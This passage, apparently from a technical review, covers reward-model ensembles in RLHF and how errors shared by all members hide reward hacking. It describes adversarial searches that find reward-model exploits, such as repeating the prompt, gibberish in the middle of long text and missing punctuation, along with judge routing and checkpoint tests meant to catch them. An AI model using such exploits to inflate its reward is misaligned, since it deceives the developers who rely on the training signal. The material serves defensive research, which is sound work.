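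Differences worked better because some shared errors cancelled. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. Similarly, if a reward model's error raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, it doesn't affect comparisons between them. An exploit raises the scores of only some responses, so its error doesn't cancel. Even in the survey study, disagreement between the models was better for ranking estimates than for showing that they were valid. After excluding the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict were still invalid, down from 63.7%.

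Agreement between models can be much stronger evidence when the models solve problems themselves. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), models from different families each solved a problem, and their most common answer determined which of 12 candidate solutions to select. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, this method reached 56.7% accuracy, as high as a perfect selector could have achieved with the same candidates. A majority vote among repeated answers from one model reached 36.7%.

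Much of the difference is probably due to how many wrong answers each task allows. A competition problem has many, so two mistaken models seldom give the same one. Liu found no AIME problem on which the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer, but the panel did so on 3.0% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options. When judges choose between two responses, any two mistaken judges must agree. A wrong reward score can only be too high or too low, so reward models have far more opportunity to make the same kind of error than models solving a competition problem do.

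These studies also tested agreement on questions or candidates that nobody had optimized against the panel, and optimization can change how reliable agreement is. Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses on which all reward models agree, 95% are sound and score 1 point, while 5% are shared errors and score 3 points. Before training, agreement is right 95% of the time. After training with β = 0.5, the sound responses have a relative weight of 0.95e², or 7.0, and the shared errors have a relative weight of 0.05e⁶, or 20.2. About 74% of the responses in this group are now shared errors. A disagreement penalty doesn't change these figures, because the reward models agree on every response in the group.

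## Making uncertainty visible where reward models agree and are wrong

An error that every reward model in an ensemble makes stays hidden until a model or person who doesn't make it scores the same response. To expose such errors, a team can vary the ensemble's members, search for responses on which they disagree, consult an outside evaluator, or collect new labels on the current policy's responses.

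### Members that differ by design

An ensemble can expose an error only if the error's cause varies between members. Using different pretraining seeds, which improved the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, can expose mistakes that come from one pretrained network, but not a bias in preference labels that all members learn from. Training members on labels from different annotators could expose that bias if the annotators don't share it.

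In the earlier length example, five reward models score a 1,000-word answer at about 10 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, although its true value is 2. Suppose a team retrains three of them on labels from annotators who don't favour length, and these three now score the answer correctly, so the five scores are about 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2. The mean minus the standard deviation falls from 9.3 to 1.3, slightly below the true value. The team has to pay for more labels and find annotators with different biases, and it may not be able to check in advance whether their biases differ.

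An approach that takes less compute adds a training term that pushes ensemble members apart. An and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, started from a method that uses the lowest of N Q-values in each training target. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that method often needs a large ensemble to perform stably. An and colleagues added a penalty on the similarity between the Q-functions' gradients with respect to the action. If the members agree at a recorded action, these gradients determine how quickly the members diverge as the action changes. For gradients of length 1 with an average cosine similarity of c, the variance of the gradients, summed over all directions, is (N − 1)(1 − c)/N. With ten members, lowering c from 0.95 to 0 raises this variance from 0.045 to 0.9, so disagreement near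 the data grows much faster.

Text has no continuous action to vary, so Zhai and colleagues apply their diversity term to the members' weights. Maximizing the rank of the stacked weight matrices is computationally intractable, so they maximize the nuclear norm instead. Members with very different weights can still make the same mistake. For example, if a response's length affects many parts of the network's internal state, each member can learn to reward length from a different part.

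Neither term depends on which scores are wrong, so both may add disagreement where the scores are correct. In the earlier example with an ordinary response O, a sound improvement V and an exploit U, a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gave an expected true reward of 0.65. If a diversity term added 2 to the variance of both V and U, the expected true reward would drop to 0.12, because the larger penalty would take one point of reward from V as well as U. If V and U had equal variances, adding 2 to both would still leave the penalty unable to distinguish them.

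Even very different kinds of model can share errors when they learn from the same data. McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, combined a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar past cases. On 82,332 records of network traffic, both were wrong on the same 13.4% of records, compared with an expected 3.8% if their errors had been independent. The two classifiers agreed in 57.2% of the cases that the combined system got wrong, so sending only their disagreements to human review would have missed most of its errors. A larger forest with fewer input features was slightly more accurate but disagreed less often with the other classifier, and the share of errors made in agreement rose from 55.5% to 57.2%.

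The researchers also tried a third kind of classifier, a support vector machine. It increased useful disagreement on the network data but didn't help on the hospital records, where it tended to agree with the existing system. These classifiers work on tables, not text, so the percentages don't carry over to reward models. A team can still run the same check on its own ensemble by measuring how often the members are wrong together on responses of known quality.

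### Searching for responses that split the ensemble

Instead of waiting for the policy to find an exploit, a team can search for one and add it to the reward model's training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with two reward models, a target R₁ and a second model R₂. Their method, Adv-RM, has four steps:

1. Train a separate policy by reinforcement learning to maximize R₁(x, y) − wR₂(x, y), with a much lower reward for any response whose R₁ score isn't above the initial policy's average for that prompt.
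2. Keep the responses that pass this threshold and whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one, as the rejected response, with an above-average response from the initial policy, as the chosen one.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and repeat.

The experiments used weights w of 8, 10 and 12 (λ in the paper). Maximizing plain disagreement could produce responses that both models score highly, but to different degrees. A large w instead favours responses that R₂ scores poorly. With equal weights, the attack's success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16%.

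The attack worked on three of the leading public reward models of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which an evaluator preferred the ordinary response, although the target reward model had given the adversarial one a higher score:

| Target reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
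| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model gave them to text without punctuation. Llama 405B missed most of the errors in the one reward model built on Llama. Llama 405B and that reward model may share mistakes, which is a reason to choose an outside judge from another model family.

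Retraining reward models on the adversarial pairs let policies train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, but improved their best quality only slightly. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU hours in total, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

The search cannot find errors that R₁ and R₂ share. If the two models' scores are q + b + c + u₁ and q + b + c + u₂, with true quality q, constant b, shared error c and individual errors u₁ and u₂, then

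R₁ − wR₂ = (1 − w)(q + b + c) + u₁ − wu₂.

With w = 10, each extra point of shared error lowers the search's reward by 9 points. Suppose the true quality of a response is −2. If only R₁ overrates it, so that R₁ gives it 2 and R₂ gives it −2, the search's reward is 2 − 10 × (−2) = 22. If both models give it 2, the reward is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18. Training therefore steers the adversarial policy away from the shared exploit, even though an ordinary policy would get a high reward for it.

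Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that all reward models overrate. Their transfer tests also suggest that most of the errors it found were specific to one model. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. The search stopped succeeding after two rounds, but R₁ and R₂ could still have shared any number of errors.

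The experiments also raise a doubt about penalizing disagreement throughout training. The correlation between two reward models' disagreement and response quality, as measured by a gold reward model, was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for adversarial ones. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding adversarial examples but could add noise as a penalty. The −0.70 correlation was measured on responses the search selected for low R₂ scores, so it may not hold for a policy that exploits both models.

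### Asking a stronger judge

An outside evaluator can reveal an error that the whole ensemble shares, if the evaluator doesn't share it too and is asked to judge a response where the error occurs. Exact answer checks are cheap but work only for tasks such as mathematics and code. People can judge almost anything, but they are slow and expensive. A language model that reasons before it answers falls between the two in cost and in the range of tasks it can judge.

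Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send only uncertain comparisons to such a judge. Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt never arises. From the network's final internal state, it computes a feature vector φ, a raw score g and the uncertainty

u = √(1 + aφᵀΣφ),

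where a is a scaling factor and Σ is an inverse evidence matrix like the one in the Bayesian last-layer method. The predicted difference is g/u. Like other distance-based estimates, u can be high even where several reward models would agree. If u exceeds a threshold, the language model DeepSeek-R1 compares the responses instead.

Xu and colleagues trained this reward model on 6,766 preference pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on two reward-model benchmarks. RM-Bench is the harder one because it pits style against content. The table gives accuracy in percent according to which pairs went to the judge:

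| Benchmark | None | Most uncertain | As many at random | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 42.5% of pairs sent | 87.3 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% of pairs sent | 68.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but sending it those pairs still scored higher than sending random pairs for the same total time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and scored 90.6%, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and scored 89.1%.

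The reward model also makes errors on RM-Bench pairs where it is confident. Sending the remaining 55.9% of pairs to the judge would raise overall accuracy by another 6.2 points, or about 11 points on those pairs alone. Uncertainty-based routing leaves these errors in the training signal.

The benefit was smaller in policy training. Without a judge, the trained policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Sending the judge 18.3% of pairs, chosen for their uncertainty, raised this to 29.8%, while sending about as many at random gave 28.5%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

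Some measures of uncertainty hardly help to choose which cases to send to a better evaluator. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that routing by the gap between a judge's scores captured only 5% of the gain from the best possible routing, while asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval and routing by its width captured 26%. A small gap can mean that the prompt is hard or that the responses are equally good, and a better evaluator can add little in the second case. Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by routing on u instead of g, because g mainly reflects how evenly people would divide.

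To catch confident errors, a team has to check some responses at random. If 5% of the responses on which the ensemble agrees are shared errors, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. At 1%, the same chance requires 299 checks. A team should draw these responses from the current policy, because optimization makes shared errors more common.

### Estimating shared error with two anchors

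Checks on individual responses can also show how large the shared error is overall. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the ensemble with two outside measures of quality, which they call anchors. Let e be the error of the ensemble's mean score, after removing any constant for the prompt, and let the anchors give q + η₁ and q + η₂. Subtracting each anchor from the ensemble's score leaves e − η₁ and e − η₂, apart from that constant. The covariance of these apparent errors is

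Var(e) − Cov(e, η₁) − Cov(e, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with e, only Var(e) remains. With a single anchor, the result would also include the variance of that anchor's noise, Var(η₁). In simulations with a true variance of 0.625, the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of that value at every noise level.

The estimate is too high if the anchors' errors are correlated only with each other, and it can be too low if they are also correlated with the ensemble's errors. For example, if the ensemble and both anchors overrate long answers in exactly the same way, the variance of that length error appears in all four terms, added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels out of the estimate. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate learned judge.

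They also turned the estimate into a guarantee. For each of m prompts, they sample two responses and take the difference between the responses' apparent errors under each anchor, Δ₁ and Δ₂. The estimated variance is the average of Δ₁Δ₂/2. For scores between 0 and 1, the true variance is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than this estimate plus

4√(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

On GSM8K, one anchor was an exact answer check and the other was a learned reward model. With 80 pairs and δ = 0.025, the added margin was 0.61, while the median estimate was 0.017. The resulting limit on the ensemble's error was as wide as the whole scale in all 855 settings, so the certificate was valid only because no error could have exceeded the limit.

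The margin shrinks with 1/√m, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Even if the variance were known to be 0.017, the bound for a search over 32 responses would cover the whole scale, because it allows for rare but very large errors. For now, the two-anchor estimate is more useful as a diagnostic than as a guarantee. Where an exact check exists, a team can use it in both places and avoid the independence condition.

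### New preferences on the current policy's outputs

A router corrects individual verdicts but leaves the reward model unchanged. To move the region where the reward models have been validated, a team can sample responses from the current policy, ask annotators to compare them, and retrain the models on those comparisons. The uncertainty penalty should then fall for the kinds of response that annotators have checked.

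If every current answer is a list, annotators should also compare current answers with ones from an earlier policy, so that the data show whether lists are better than prose. In the linear theory with a prior of strength 1, an untested direction has a width of 1. Each comparison between responses with equal scores that differ by one unit in that direction adds 0.25 to the evidence, so 100 comparisons reduce the width to 1/√26, about 0.20. The width shrinks whether or not annotators approve of the new responses, but if they disapprove, the mean score should fall.

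Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how confident annotators are, because an ordinary label is the same for a 51% preference and a 99% preference. Training reward models on this confidence should make their uncertainty estimates better calibrated, and the penalty therefore more reliable.

Evidence for repeated retraining comes mainly from Adv-RM, where two rounds gave the best policies and further rounds added little. That experiment doesn't test relabelling directly, because the responses came from an adversarial policy and the researchers assumed that each was worse than its partner instead of asking annotators. In the tests on public reward models, human annotators confirmed the assumption for 79% to 100% of pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest having people label the most uncertain outputs and feeding the labels back into the reward model, but they didn't try it.

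It is also unclear whether choosing examples to label by their uncertainty works better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving found no advantage in using ensemble disagreement to choose training examples for reward models. Afrin and Shihab ran a small pilot that used disagreement to choose preference data for training a policy directly. The pilot had three training seeds and one outside judge, so it could not establish a benefit or rule out a meaningful one. Xu and colleagues got more favourable results by routing uncertain pairs to a judge, but a judge's verdict helps immediately, while a new training label helps only if the reward model generalizes from it.

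Random selection is better than selection by disagreement at finding errors that all members of the ensemble share. If an exploit that every member rewards makes up 5% of the policy's output, 1,000 random responses will include about 50 examples of it, while the 1,000 responses with the most disagreement may include none. A team that uses uncertainty to choose which responses to label should therefore reserve part of its budget for a random sample.

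### A test at every checkpoint

A team can find out during training whether its penalty is missing a shared error. The test needs a measure of quality that played no part in training the reward models or the policy:

1. Set aside a fixed set of prompts. Sample responses from the reference policy and record the ensemble's mean score, its disagreement and the independent quality measure. Put the members' scores on a common scale first.
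2. At regular checkpoints, sample new responses to the same prompts and record the same quantities, along with the KL divergence from the reference policy. Record the 95th percentile of disagreement as well as the average, since a few disputed responses can disappear in an average.
3. Compare checkpoints prompt by prompt and calculate a confidence interval for each change.
4. Look for stretches in which quality falls while disagreement stays flat or declines.
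5. Read a random sample of responses from any such stretch and ask annotators to compare them with responses from before the decline.

The two curves suggest different responses:

| Quality | Disagreement | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The penalty is too weak | A larger λ |
| Falls | Flat or falls | The members share an error | An earlier checkpoint, a larger β, new labels |
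| Rises | Rises | The policy is finding good but unfamiliar responses | New labels, then perhaps a smaller λ |
| Rises | Flat or falls | No sign of a problem | Continued random checks |

Flat disagreement alone is not reassuring, so the quality measure has to be sensitive enough to detect a decline. Suppose the measure is a pass rate near 50%, and results on the same prompt correlate at 0.5 between checkpoints. The 95% margin for a change is then about 4.4 percentage points with 500 prompts and 2.2 with 2,000. Over 20 comparisons, one is likely to cross such a margin by chance, so a team should confirm any decline on fresh prompts before acting on it.

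The team should also check whether disagreement identifies poor responses within a single checkpoint, since disagreement and error may be correlated over a run only because both grow. For each checkpoint, the team can match responses with similar mean scores and test whether those with more disagreement are worse. If they aren't, raising λ will mostly discourage responses at random.
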